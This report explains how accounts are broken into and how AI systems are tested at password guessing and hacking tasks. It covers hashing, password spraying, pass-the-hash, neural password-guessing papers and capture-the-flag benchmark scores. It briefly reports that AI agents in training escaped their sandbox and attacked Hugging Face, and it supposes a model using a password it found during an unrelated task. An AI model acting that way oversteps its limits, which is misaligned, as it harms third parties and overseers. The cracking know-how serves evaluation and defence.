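# Testing whether AI systems can crack passwords and break into accounts

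## How accounts are broken into, and what a capability test measures

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test whether AI systems can guess passwords, misuse stolen logins, take over accounts and spread an intrusion from one machine through a whole network. Developers run many of these tests before releasing a model and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know how hard the task was. Ordinary software has recovered badly stored passwords for decades, but getting from one employee's laptop to control of a company's network is the work of a skilled intruder.

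A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a key or a login token. Account compromise means gaining use of someone else's account by any method. Guessing the password is the oldest method and the easiest to quantify. Its difficulty depends largely on how the system stores the password.

### How systems store passwords

A well-designed service stores a password hash for each user instead of the password itself. It computes the hash with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the server hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database cannot read the passwords, but can still guess them by hashing one candidate after another and checking each result for a match.

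Two additions make this slower. One is the salt, a random value that the system mixes into each password before hashing and stores beside the hash. Without a salt, users with the same password have the same hash, so an attacker can hash a large dictionary once and look up every stolen hash in the result. Salting forces the attacker to repeat that work for each account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the login rules for federal agencies. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* set a minimum salt length of 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. However, a salt isn't secret, and it doesn't slow an attack on one particular account.

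The other addition is to make hashing deliberately slow. General-purpose hash functions such as MD5 and the SHA family are fast, and graphics cards can compute billions of these hashes a second. Functions made for passwords, such as bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2, require far more work per hash, and some also require a lot of memory, which removes much of the graphics card's advantage. A setting called the cost factor controls the amount of work. NIST advises services to set it as high as they can without hurting their own performance and to raise it as computers get faster. A user who logs in once a day will not notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but an attacker faces that delay on every guess.

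Protecting passwords with a slow hash can be useless if the site also stores a fast hash of the same passwords. Ashley Madison, a dating site whose user data leaked in 2015, had protected its passwords with bcrypt but also kept MD5 hashes for many of them. A group of password crackers attacked the MD5 hashes and recovered about 11 million passwords.

### Offline and online guessing

In offline guessing, an attacker checks guesses against a stolen password hash, limited only by computing power. In online guessing, the attacker tries them on a live login page, where the service can count failures and lock the account. NIST requires the service to disable that way of logging in after at most 100 consecutive failures. The agency chose this limit with six-digit codes in mind, because 100 guesses at a million possible codes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

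Attackers use password spraying to avoid lockouts. They try one common password on many accounts, wait, and then try another, so that no account collects many failed logins. The method takes little effort and is extremely common. More than 97% of the identity-based attacks in Microsoft's 2025 security report relied on spraying or brute-force guessing, according to *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, on the trade news site Help Net Security.

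The time needed to crack a password depends heavily on how fast the attacker can guess. If a password has eight characters, each drawn at random from the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, there are 95⁸ possibilities, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵. At an illustrative 10¹¹ guesses a second, which is plausible for a fast hash and a large set of graphics cards, a full search takes about 18 hours. At 10⁴ guesses a second, a rate that a slow hash might impose, it takes about 21,000 years. On average, the attacker finds the password halfway through the search. Adding a ninth random character multiplies the search times by 95, so the 18-hour search would take about 73 days.

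Few people choose passwords at random. In 2009 an attacker published 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks and stored its users' passwords in plain text. The most common was "123456", and nearly half were names, slang, dictionary words or trivial patterns such as neighbouring keys. Rules that require a mixture of characters help less than one might expect, because people satisfy them in the same few ways. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of a user who wants "password" and chooses "Password1!" when the site requires a capital, a digit and a symbol. NIST has since dropped such rules and now asks for length (at least 15 characters where the password is the only protection) and a blocklist of common and leaked passwords.

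An attacker therefore tries passwords from a list, starting with the most likely. The table compares the random password with a human-chosen one that is billionth on such a list.

| Setting | Random, eight characters (full search) | Human-chosen, billionth on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, fast hash, 10¹¹ guesses a second | about 18 hours | a hundredth of a second |
| Offline, slow hash, 10⁴ guesses a second | about 21,000 years | about 28 hours |
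| Online, 100 guesses allowed | 1 chance in 66 trillion | out of reach |

In password guessing itself, a neural network trained on leaked passwords can only improve the order of the guesses, and it does not make a hash quicker to compute. A better order helps most when an attacker can make few guesses, as with slow hashes and live login pages. It does not help against a password that a machine generated at random, because every order of guessing is then equally good.

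### Routes that need no guessing

Attackers break into many accounts without guessing the password, and a longer password is no defence against these attacks. NIST notes that phishing and keystroke-recording malware work as well on a complex password as on a simple one.

The simplest way to break into accounts is to reuse leaked passwords. People use the same password on several sites, so an attacker takes the usernames and passwords from one breach and tries them on other sites. One attempt per account is enough, so a limit on failed logins does little to stop the attack.

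Phishing tricks the user into handing over the credential, usually on an imitation login page. Analysts at Verizon, the US telecoms company, found in their yearly study of data breaches that phishers now have more success with voice calls and text messages than with email, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

An attacker can also steal a session token. The server issues this token after a successful login, and the browser sends it with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies a valid token can usually take over the session. Criminals use malware called infostealers to collect tokens and saved passwords, which brokers then sell to ransomware groups.

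Programmers and administrators also leave passwords and keys in scripts, settings files and shared folders, where anyone who has got into the machine can search for them. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity looked for AI coding assistants on the machines it had infected and used them to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

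Finally, a flaw in the software may let an attacker bypass the login altogether. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) ranks software flaws as the most common way in, at the start of 31% of breaches. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) gives a figure of 13% for misused credentials. This is the first time in the study's 19 years that credentials have not ranked first. AI is unlikely to explain the change, because the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws. Help Net Security blames slow patching, as the organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

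Microsoft's figures, from intrusions its own staff investigated between July 2025 and June 2026, are rather different. Of those intrusions, 23% began with phishing, up from 7% the year before, and 24% began with flaws in applications exposed to the internet, up from 15%. The two companies see different victims and sort the cases differently, so neither ranking is conclusive. Microsoft's 97% for guessing does not contradict these rankings, because it is a share of attacks, most of which fail, and the rankings cover only intrusions that succeeded.

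Rankings of how attackers first get in also understate the role of credentials later in an intrusion. Help Net Security, citing the same Microsoft data, reports that attackers gathered more credentials once inside in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account. A test that covers only the first login would miss that stage.

### What multi-factor authentication and passkeys change

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of a different kind, typically something the user has (a phone or a hardware key) as well as something the user knows. A guessed or leaked password is therefore not enough to log in. Microsoft claimed in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks.

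The 99% figure should be read alongside the 97% above, which comes from the same year's report. If nearly all recorded attacks are attempts to guess a password, almost any second factor will stop nearly all recorded attacks. The 99% is therefore not an estimate of how well multi-factor authentication works against a competent phisher. Codes that the user types in by hand are vulnerable to phishing. As NIST explains, nothing ties the code to the page where the user enters it, so an imitation site can pass it to the real one and log in. Attackers can also get past requests that the user approves with a tap, by sending them repeatedly until the user accepts one to make them stop.

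Passkeys block phishing by removing the typed secret. The user's device holds a private key, and the site holds only the matching public key, which can't be used to log in. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number and the device signs it with the private key. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, ties each key to its site's domain name, so the device has no valid key for an imitation site with a different name. There is no password to guess or reuse, and a thief who copies the site's database finds no password hashes to attack. However, cloud services copy many passkeys between a user's devices, which makes the cloud account worth attacking.

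Multi-factor authentication protects only the login itself, and a stolen session token bypasses it, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a blog post by a security vendor and so not a disinterested source. This fits NIST's account of session secrets, which a server issues after the user has proved who they are. Multi-factor authentication also doesn't cover every account. Help Net Security singles out service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs and which have no person available to confirm a login. Microsoft (2026) still counts phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and passkeys among the best safeguards, along with tight control over which accounts hold special privileges.

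### Why one account can open a whole company

Those privileges matter because the machines on a company network share a system of accounts and permissions. Active Directory, the Windows system for managing a company's accounts, keeps a central record of users, computers and permissions, grouped into a domain. Employees can log in with the same password on any machine they have permission to use. A domain administrator can access almost anything in the domain, reset other people's passwords and install software. Control of the domain is therefore a natural goal for an intruder, and a natural endpoint for tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where a multi-step attack can do no harm.

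Intruders usually reach their target through lateral movement, which means using one machine or account to get into others in the same network. Password hashes can help them do this even without being cracked. In NTLM, an older Windows login method that many networks still accept, the server sends a random challenge and the user's computer calculates the reply from the password hash. This was designed to keep the password off the network, but it also lets anyone who has the hash produce a correct reply. If an administrator has logged in to a machine that an intruder later controls, the administrator's hash may still be in its memory, and the intruder can use it to log in elsewhere.

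Security specialists call this "pass the hash". The arithmetic of the previous pages doesn't apply to it, since a random password of 30 characters is no safer against it than "123456". So a model can do well in a network test without cracking any passwords, and skill at cracking passwords is poor evidence of skill at moving through a network.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under controlled conditions. The testers choose a task and a target, define success, give the model tools (often a command line on an isolated machine) and set a token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write in one attempt. They then run the task many times and count the successes. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, and if it is half-hearted, the resulting low score is poor evidence of what the model can do.

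The same test runs can yield several success rates, so a reader has to know which one a developer has chosen to publish. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave 50 newly written hacking challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model of the time. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges (24%), but only 209 of its 1,270 attempts succeeded (16%). It solved eight of the ten easiest challenges and none of the twelve hardest. The model is long out of date, but the point about percentages still applies.

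The Google DeepMind team also raised the harder problem of what a score implies outside the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is AI reducing the effort needed for stages of an attack that used to take a lot of time, labour or expertise. On that view, a high score matters most on a step that used to hold attackers back. Computers could easily test billions of guesses against a fast hash long before language models existed. But a person had to read through thousands of files for a stray password, or work out which of forty accounts leads to the administrator. A model that does this work reliably reduces the effort of an attack far more than one that tests guesses.

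A model's capability is what it can do when someone instructs and equips it to try. Its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access, determine what the public version permits. A model that can break into a server may still refuse every member of the public who asks for help with it. Another model may refuse such requests in conversation but, during a harmless task, use a password it finds in a file because that gets the job done. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in training for cybersecurity work escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A test of whether a model can break into such a company when told to does not estimate how often it will do so unasked.

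Testers who want to measure capability often switch the safeguards off, because otherwise a refusal and a failure can get the same score, and testers may mistake a dangerous model for a weak one. Safeguards can also fail after release: users find ways around them, thieves may copy the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can try to train it not to refuse. A score without safeguards indicates what could happen if they failed. Finding out what an ordinary customer can obtain takes a separate test with the safeguards on.

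There are several kinds of evidence. Guessing experiments count how many leaked passwords a model finds within a fixed number of tries. Capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained exercises that test single skills by having the model find a hidden string. Simulated networks called cyber ranges test whether a model can combine many steps. Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI system's help. Records of real intrusions involve live targets and real defenders, but they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

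## Password-guessing experiments

Researchers test password guessing by training a program on part of a leaked password list and counting how many of the remaining passwords it finds. In these experiments, neural networks usually find more passwords than older tools once they can make many millions of guesses. The size of the lead depends on which older tool is used for comparison. The strongest neural model in the broadest comparison dates from 2016. Large language models have helped more with guessing a particular person's password when the attacker already has that person's details or an old password.

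### How researchers score the guesses

The most common measure is the share of test passwords that a program finds within a fixed number of guesses. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) trained a language model on 9.5 million passwords from the RockYou leak and tested it on 2.4 million others. The model found about 537,000 of them, or 22.53%, in 100 million guesses.

The score depends on how researchers prepare the lists. They usually make sure no test password also appears in the training list, so a program gains nothing by repeating what it has seen. This is a sensible test of whether a program has learned general patterns, but it leaves out a real attacker's first step, trying the leaked passwords unchanged. Many researchers also delete duplicates from the test list, so a password chosen by thousands of people counts only once.

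Experiments that target individuals often use Hit@k, the percentage of users whose real password is among the first k guesses for them. If a program finds the passwords of 30 out of 1,000 users within ten guesses each, its Hit@10 is 3%. Several of these experiments allow 100 guesses per user, which is also NIST's limit on consecutive failed logins.

Generating 10¹⁴ guesses to find one password's rank would take far too long, but researchers can estimate the rank using a model that assigns a probability to every possible password. An attacker would try the most probable passwords first, so a password's rank depends on how many others have a higher probability under the model. The Monte Carlo method estimates that number from a random sample. The researcher draws n passwords from the model, keeps those more probable than the target, and adds up 1/(n·p) for each, where p is the drawn password's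 probability. A password with probability p appears about n·p times in n draws, so this weighting counts each one once on average.

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.0005 and the researcher draws five passwords, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001. The last is less probable than the target, so it is not counted. The other four contribute 2, 10, 20 and 200, so the target's estimated rank is about 232. One draw accounts for 200 of the 232, so a usable estimate needs a far larger sample.

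*Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) used the method to compare neural models with older statistical ones on 100 leaks. A defender can also take the lowest rank that any of several models gives a password as a cautious estimate of its strength. The method doesn't work for programs that produce guesses without assigning probabilities to them. It also doesn't account for how long a model takes to generate guesses. A password at rank 10¹² is safe from a model that needs years to produce that many.

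### From word lists to neural networks

The standard cracking tools, Hashcat and John the Ripper, start from lists of words and leaked passwords and vary them by rules, such as adding a digit or replacing "a" with "4". Writing good rules takes expertise, but *PassGAN* (Hitaj and Ateniese, 2017) mentions several leaks from which crackers recovered well over 90% of the passwords, leaving little room for AI to improve on their results.

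Statistical models replaced some handwritten rules with patterns counted in leaked password lists. Narayanan and a colleague introduced Markov models to password guessing in 2005, according to *KAPG* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A Markov model estimates the probability of each character from the few before it. For example, "k" is likely after "mon". Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole password. OMEN, a later program, lists passwords in decreasing order of that probability (*A Survey on Password Guessing*, 2022).

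In 2009 Weir and colleagues introduced probabilistic context-free grammars, which split a password into blocks of letters, digits and symbols. Suppose 1% of passwords consist of six letters followed by two digits and a symbol. If "monkey" makes up 0.5% of six-letter blocks, "12" 8% of two-digit blocks and "!" 40% of single symbols, the grammar gives "monkey12!" a probability of 1.6 in a million, even if that password never appeared in the training list. The grammar cracked 28% to 129% more passwords than John the Ripper, according to the summary in Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), *When Intelligence Fails*.

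In 2016, Melicher and colleagues used a neural network to model password guessing. Their model, FLA (for "fast, lean and accurate"), predicts one character at a time, as a Markov model does, but it bases each prediction on all the preceding characters rather than only the last few. They built it for defence, and it was small enough to run in a web browser and warn users about weak passwords as they typed.

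### PassGAN and the claim of 2023

PassGAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces imitation passwords, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. This trains the first network to produce better imitations without anyone having to specify what passwords look like.

Hitaj and Ateniese trained PassGAN on RockYou passwords of up to ten characters. It found 43.6% of the test passwords, and about 34% when they excluded those that also appeared in the training list. For LinkedIn passwords, the paper reports 34.2% with the same exclusion, but the counts printed beside that figure give 21.9%. PassGAN had to make many more guesses to match the other tools. Hitaj and Ateniese argued that this hardly matters, because an attacker can generate guesses in advance and store about 10¹² of them on a cheap 8-terabyte drive.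 They also found that adding PassGAN's guesses to Hashcat's raised the number of matches by 51% to 73%.

Critics objected to the comparison almost immediately. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall, the project behind John the Ripper, a critic who signed himself Matt (2017) called PassGAN's results "very poor". He pointed out that the team had run John the Ripper with an unusual set of rules instead of its default ones. He also objected that the team had shown only that Hashcat plus PassGAN beat Hashcat alone. Almost any second method will find something the first missed, so the useful comparison would have been with Hashcat plus another conventional attack. Matt was writing about the first version of the paper. The team later fixed a fault that had cut PassGAN's output of distinct passwords to about a quarter, and added comparisons with Markov models and FLA.

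Press coverage also confused the measure. Dark Reading's *PassGAN* reported that the system had matched 47% of the test passwords, then restated this as 47% of the passwords that PassGAN generated. Going by the scores that Anand and colleagues list, fewer than two in a thousand of 100 million passwords generated by PassGAN match anything in the test list.

In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PassGAN and five other neural models and ran them under identical conditions on eight sets of leaked passwords. With 500 million guesses, PassGAN found 8.9% of the test passwords on average, the lowest score of the six. PassGAN's developers had reported that it roughly matched FLA, which found 49.2% in this test.

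In 2023, news reports nevertheless claimed that PassGAN could crack about half of common passwords within a minute. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the hash function and the hardware. At an illustrative rate of 10¹¹ guesses a second for a fast hash, a program can make 6 × 10¹² guesses in a minute. There are only about 2.8 × 10¹² strings of eight lowercase letters and digits, so it could try them all in about 28 seconds without AI or a word list. Corrias and colleagues found that about 70% of the RockYou passwords have eight characters or fewer, and capitals are uncommon in most leaks. Exhaustive search should therefore crack roughly half of such a list in a minute, so the claim is not evidence that PassGAN guesses well.

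### Newer models and their baselines

*PassGPT* (2023) introduced a language model that learns passwords the way a chatbot's underlying model learns sentences, by predicting what comes next. The model uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but was trained only on leaked passwords. It guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as GAN-based methods.

A GAN was easy to beat at guessing passwords. The scores below are from the test by Corrias and colleagues, which used 500 million guesses and passwords of up to 12 characters.

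| Model | Type | Average found | 4–7 characters | 8–10 characters | 11–12 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA (2016) | recurrent neural network | 49.2% | 73.0% | 36.4% | 11.6% |
| PassGPT (2023) | language model | 37.2% | 55.6% | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| PLR-GAN | improved version of PassGAN | 14.9% | 33.0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| PassGAN (2017) | GAN | 8.9% | 19.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Three of the four authors had helped develop PassFlow, another of the six models, but it came fourth, so there is no sign that they favoured it.

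Older tools did better here than headlines about AI would suggest. On the two smallest leaks, Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA. On the two hardest, LinkedIn and the web-hosting company 000webhost, a probabilistic grammar came within a few percentage points of FLA. Hashcat fell behind on the larger leaks, partly because of how the test was set up. The version tested applies every rule to one word before moving to the next, and the team cut off its output at the guess limit, so on a long list it never reached most of the words. An experienced cracker would have used a shorter list or fewer rules. Corrias and colleagues expect more advanced language models to increase their lead over traditional tools, although in their results a network from 2016 beat the newest model by 12 points.

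Most of the models do much worse on passwords from a population they haven't seen. After training on RockYou, FLA guessed 60.5% of the RockYou test passwords, but 30.1% of those from Mail.ru, a Russian email service, and 18.7% of those from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. PassFlow's scores fell by only about 15% on average when the test passwords came from another culture, but they were low to begin with. A single average doesn't show how much an attacker with one of the stronger models gains from a leak that resembles the target.

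Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on old leaks. Their system, KAPG, is a Markov model that also looks up popular words from outside the leaks, so it can extend "cov" to "covid" even if the training passwords predate the pandemic. They tested it on six Chinese and six English leaks. In the abstract, they report average improvements over "state-of-the-art models" of 36.5% when the training and test passwords come from the same site, and 74.7% when they come from different ones. Those averages come from comparisons with OMEN and two probabilistic grammars. They describe KAPG's cracking performance only as comparable to that of FLA and a method based on random forests (an older machine-learning technique). KAPG takes little computation, though, and trains in about a minute.

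PassGPT+, published in 2026, starts from the finished GPT-2, which has already learned from ordinary web text, and continues its training on passwords. The idea is that people build passwords out of language, so a model that has learned English should have a head start. Anand and colleagues report these shares of the RockYou test list:

| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
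| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

PassGPT+ outperforms PassGPT, but it is hard to tell why, because PassGPT+ is also a larger network and went through the training passwords three times instead of once. Each score comes from a single run, and several of the rival scores come from earlier papers. Anand and colleagues left out the three most informative comparisons, which are a Markov model, a probabilistic grammar and FLA. Their most useful result is probably the test on a 2020 leak from which they had removed every RockYou password. PassGPT+ still found 17.72% of that list in 100 million guesses, so patterns learned from passwords leaked in 2009 remain useful to an attacker many years later.

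In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Zou, An and Wang used much larger models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Their system, PassLLM, adapts an existing language model by training a small set of extra parameters on leaked passwords. Across 11 datasets, its success rates against strangers' passwords were generally 2.87% to 17.07% higher than the best rival's. They released their code and two trained models in *Artifact for our paper*, so other researchers can check some of the main results.

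In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026) used larger language models to repeatedly rewrite the instruction that a small PassLLM model receives before it starts guessing. The share of RockYou test passwords that the small model found within 20,000 guesses rose from 2.02% to 8.48%. That is about a fourfold gain, but the original instruction was a single bare sentence, and the first rewrite already brought the score above 8%. The team also chose the best instruction by its score on the same test passwords used for the final result, which inflates that result. The average over all the rewrites in that run, 6.89%, is a safer figure and still more than three times the baseline.

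### Guess order and hash speed

How much a better guesser helps an attacker depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. Suppose a new model moves a password from rank 10 billion to rank 100 million in the guessing order. Against a slow hash, at 10,000 guesses a second, the search shrinks from about 12 days to less than three hours. Against a fast hash, at 10¹¹ guesses a second, it shrinks from a tenth of a second to a thousandth, a difference too small to notice.

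With a fast hash, the model becomes the bottleneck. KAPG generates about 588,000 guesses a second, which is quick for a program of its kind, but the graphics cards in this example could test 170,000 times as many. Hitaj and Ateniese suggested storing guesses in advance, but KAPG would need about 20 days to produce 10¹² guesses, which the cards would test in ten seconds. The stored list would be more useful against a large set of salted hashes, since the attacker could reuse it for every account. Even so, simple rules and exhaustive search suit fast hashes better, because the graphics cards can generate those guesses themselves.

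A better model doesn't help much when the attacker has only a few guesses and knows nothing about the user. The best first guesses against a stranger are the most common passwords, which anyone can look up. With 10,000 guesses, PassGPT+ did no better than Hashcat, finding about 221 of the 2.4 million test passwords while Hashcat found about 226. This test understates what language models could do with few guesses, because PassGPT+ draws its guesses at random instead of starting with the most probable. But the test list also leaves out the passwords that everybody would try first.

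So when an attacker knows nothing about the user, better guessing helps mainly against slow hashes, where the attacker can make millions or billions of guesses but can't search exhaustively. An attacker guessing at a live login page needs information about the user.

### Targeted guessing

People put names, birthdays and places in their passwords, and they reuse old passwords on new accounts. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites research showing that between 20% and 59% of users reuse a password unchanged, and another 21% to 33% slightly modify an existing one. An attacker who knows one of a person's old passwords can therefore make a good guess at that person's other passwords.

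PassLLM has different versions depending on what the attacker knows about the user. Given personal details, it guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 attempts, depending on the dataset. Zou and colleagues say that this beats the best earlier method by 15.10% to 45.98%. These must be relative gains, since a lead of 46 percentage points would be larger than the highest score. A 15% relative gain would raise a 20% success rate to 23%. The reported gain was 6.31% to 13.87% when the attacker had an old password but no personal details, and 13.44% to 36.14% when the attacker had both.

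Older or simpler methods do almost as well when the attacker has one of the user's old passwords. In 2023, *Pass2Edit* reported a neural model that learns the small edits people make to their passwords. Within 100 attempts, it guessed the passwords of 24.2% of ordinary users and 11.7% of security-conscious ones. Li and Wang's method, which looks up similar cases in its data, guessed the passwords of 25.40% of ordinary users. The papers use different data, so the small difference between their results doesn't mean much.

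What the attacker knows may matter more than the choice of model. In *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, Zou, Wang and Duan (2026) studied attackers who had learned part of a password, for example by watching someone type or recording the sound of the keys. As the title indicates, knowing a single character can double the success rate. None of these targeted-guessing experiments showed nearly as large an improvement from one model to the next.

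*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that a language model could also search a victim's social media for personal details and then generate the passwords that person is most likely to use. Older tools can already turn a name, an age and a list of hobbies into a word list, but someone has to collect those details first. An attacker with thousands of targets could not do that by hand, so automating the search might increase the threat more than ranking the guesses better would. This is a forecast about attackers, however, and the experiments described here give the model the details instead of having it find them.

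### Untrained models and cracking agents

*When Intelligence Fails* tested whether general-purpose language models can guess passwords and found that they do it poorly. Rehman and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial user profiles, each with a name, birthdate, hobbies and a password, and asked three language models with no special training on passwords for ten guesses per profile. The best model, TinyLlama, included the correct password in its ten guesses for only 1.34% of profiles (its Hit@10 score), even though the scoring ignored capitals and symbols. When a guess had to match the password's hash exactly, no model guessed any password correctly.

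The experiment can't support a general conclusion. All three models are tiny, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and were far behind the best models even in 2025. Software generated the users, so a good score would show that a method fits the software's rules, which may bear little resemblance to human habits. The paper's comparison with older methods also has errors. It gives the rule-based method's Hit@10 as 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text, and its conclusion names Flan-T5-Small as the best language model, with 0.57%, although TinyLlama scored higher. Either figure for the rule-based method is far above the best language model's 1.34%, so small models not trained for this task clearly did badly at it. The result is not evidence about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

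As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have scored a 2026 frontier model's password guesses against a real leak. The closest work has other aims. Mazin and colleagues used larger models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, only to rewrite the instruction, while a model with half a billion parameters guessed the passwords. *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026) considers ChatGPT as a replacement for GANs in generating passwords and judging their strength, focusing particularly on Indian languages.

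This gap matters for targeted guessing because a frontier model was trained on far more text about names, sports teams and popular culture than any of the models above, and it can make 100 guesses with very little compute. The gap matters less for strangers' passwords, since running such a model for billions of guesses would be slow and expensive, and a much smaller network trained on leaked passwords can make those guesses instead.

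A frontier model can also crack passwords by running cracking software instead of generating guesses itself. An AI agent, meaning a model that operates software on its own, can recognise the type of a hash, choose a word list and start Hashcat. The number of passwords recovered then depends mostly on the word list, the rules and the graphics cards, and a person using the same setup would recover just as many. Testing an agent this way measures whether it can find the hashes, pick a suitable tool and use the recovered passwords, skills that none of the experiments above measure.

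## Tests of single hacking skills

Finding a stray password and exploiting a faulty login page are different skills, and testers usually measure them separately. They use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the AI system must find a hidden string called the flag. By May 2026, the best models were solving the expert tasks in the UK government's test suite in about 70% of attempts, and the easier ones in nearly all attempts. Testers have therefore turned to real software, where success is rarer and easier to relate to a real attack.

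### How testers build and score a task

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) describes how 15 hacking tasks are set up and run. The tasks cover all 14 categories of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE. For each task, a designer writes a file that specifies one or more simulated computers, the instructions for the model and a turn limit. In each turn, the model types a command into a text terminal and receives the output. The attempt ends when the model finds the flag or runs out of turns. The software then resets the machines so the next attempt starts from the same state.

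Scoring needs little judgement because the flag is normally a random string that nobody could guess. A model gets no credit if it claims success without producing the flag, or if it completes every step except the last.

A model may also solve a task because the solution was in its training data. This is a risk with many older suites, which reuse puzzles from public hacking competitions that have published solutions. 3CB uses newly written tasks for this reason. Four of its 15 tasks were also kept private, partly so that later models could not train on them.

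The team ran each model at least ten times on each task and counted the task as within the model's ability if at least one attempt succeeded. They reasoned that an attacker can try again and may find better instructions than the testers did. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but the result then depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 78% chance in fifty. The number of attempts for a given model and task ranged from 10 to 228, so some models had far more chances than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, instead reports the average success rate, which would be 3% for the model in this example.

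Small details of the set-up also affect results. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had a completion rate 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in the XML text format than in JSON. OpenAI's o1 models did badly because safety filters interfered.

### One credential task from start to finish

One 3CB task tests whether a model can find a password that somebody has left behind. Many computers log the commands each user types, and people sometimes type a password as part of a command. The test machine has an extremely long log that contains the administrator's password in plain text. The model must find the password, use it to log in as the administrator and read the flag from a file, which it can do without cracking a hash or exploiting a software flaw.

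The designers expected the task to be very easy, but in 2024 only GPT-4o solved it, and the task's completion rate of 3% was among the lowest of the 15 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US developer Anthropic, had the best average score overall but never found the password. The designers suspected that the many irrelevant commands around the password caused the failures. GPT-4o also solved a task that most people would find much harder, which required scanning a network, finding a vulnerable service and exploiting it.

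These models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. But the result illustrates a lasting problem for test designers, who can't rely on human experience to predict what will be hard for a model.

### Which credential skills the tasks cover

Several other 3CB tasks involve credentials, but each covers only part of the corresponding real attack.

| Route | What the 3CB task tests | What it leaves out |
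|---|---|---|
| Exposed secret | finding and using one password in a long log | searching many machines that may hold no password |
| Password check in a program | working out what the program will accept | guessing a password that a person chose |
| Phishing | exploiting a target that opens every emailed link | writing a message that persuades somebody |
| Open session | taking over another user's connection to a server | stealing a session token from a browser |
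| Lasting access | adding a key that allows later logins | defenders who look for unfamiliar keys |

None of the 15 tasks includes a login page that locks after repeated failures, a second authentication factor, or a list of leaked passwords to try on other sites. The set therefore does not test password spraying or password reuse.

AISI's suite is larger and more technical. The harder tasks cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), memory flaws, disguised malware and attacks on cryptography, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The suite also tests web exploitation, a field that includes faulty login checks. Cryptography tasks generally depend on a mistake in the design or use of the encryption, so a model that solves them has not found a faster way to reverse a sound password hash.

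### Scores on the main suites

AISI's suite has 95 tasks in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that spring, scored 99% on the practitioner tier. Only the expert tier still separates the leading models. The Decoder gives these average success rates:

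| Model | Developer | Expert tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. All four percentages would fit a test of 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. AISI's earlier report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, put Mythos Preview at 73%, so that model's two published scores are further apart than the top two models' scores here. The longer trend is much clearer, since no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

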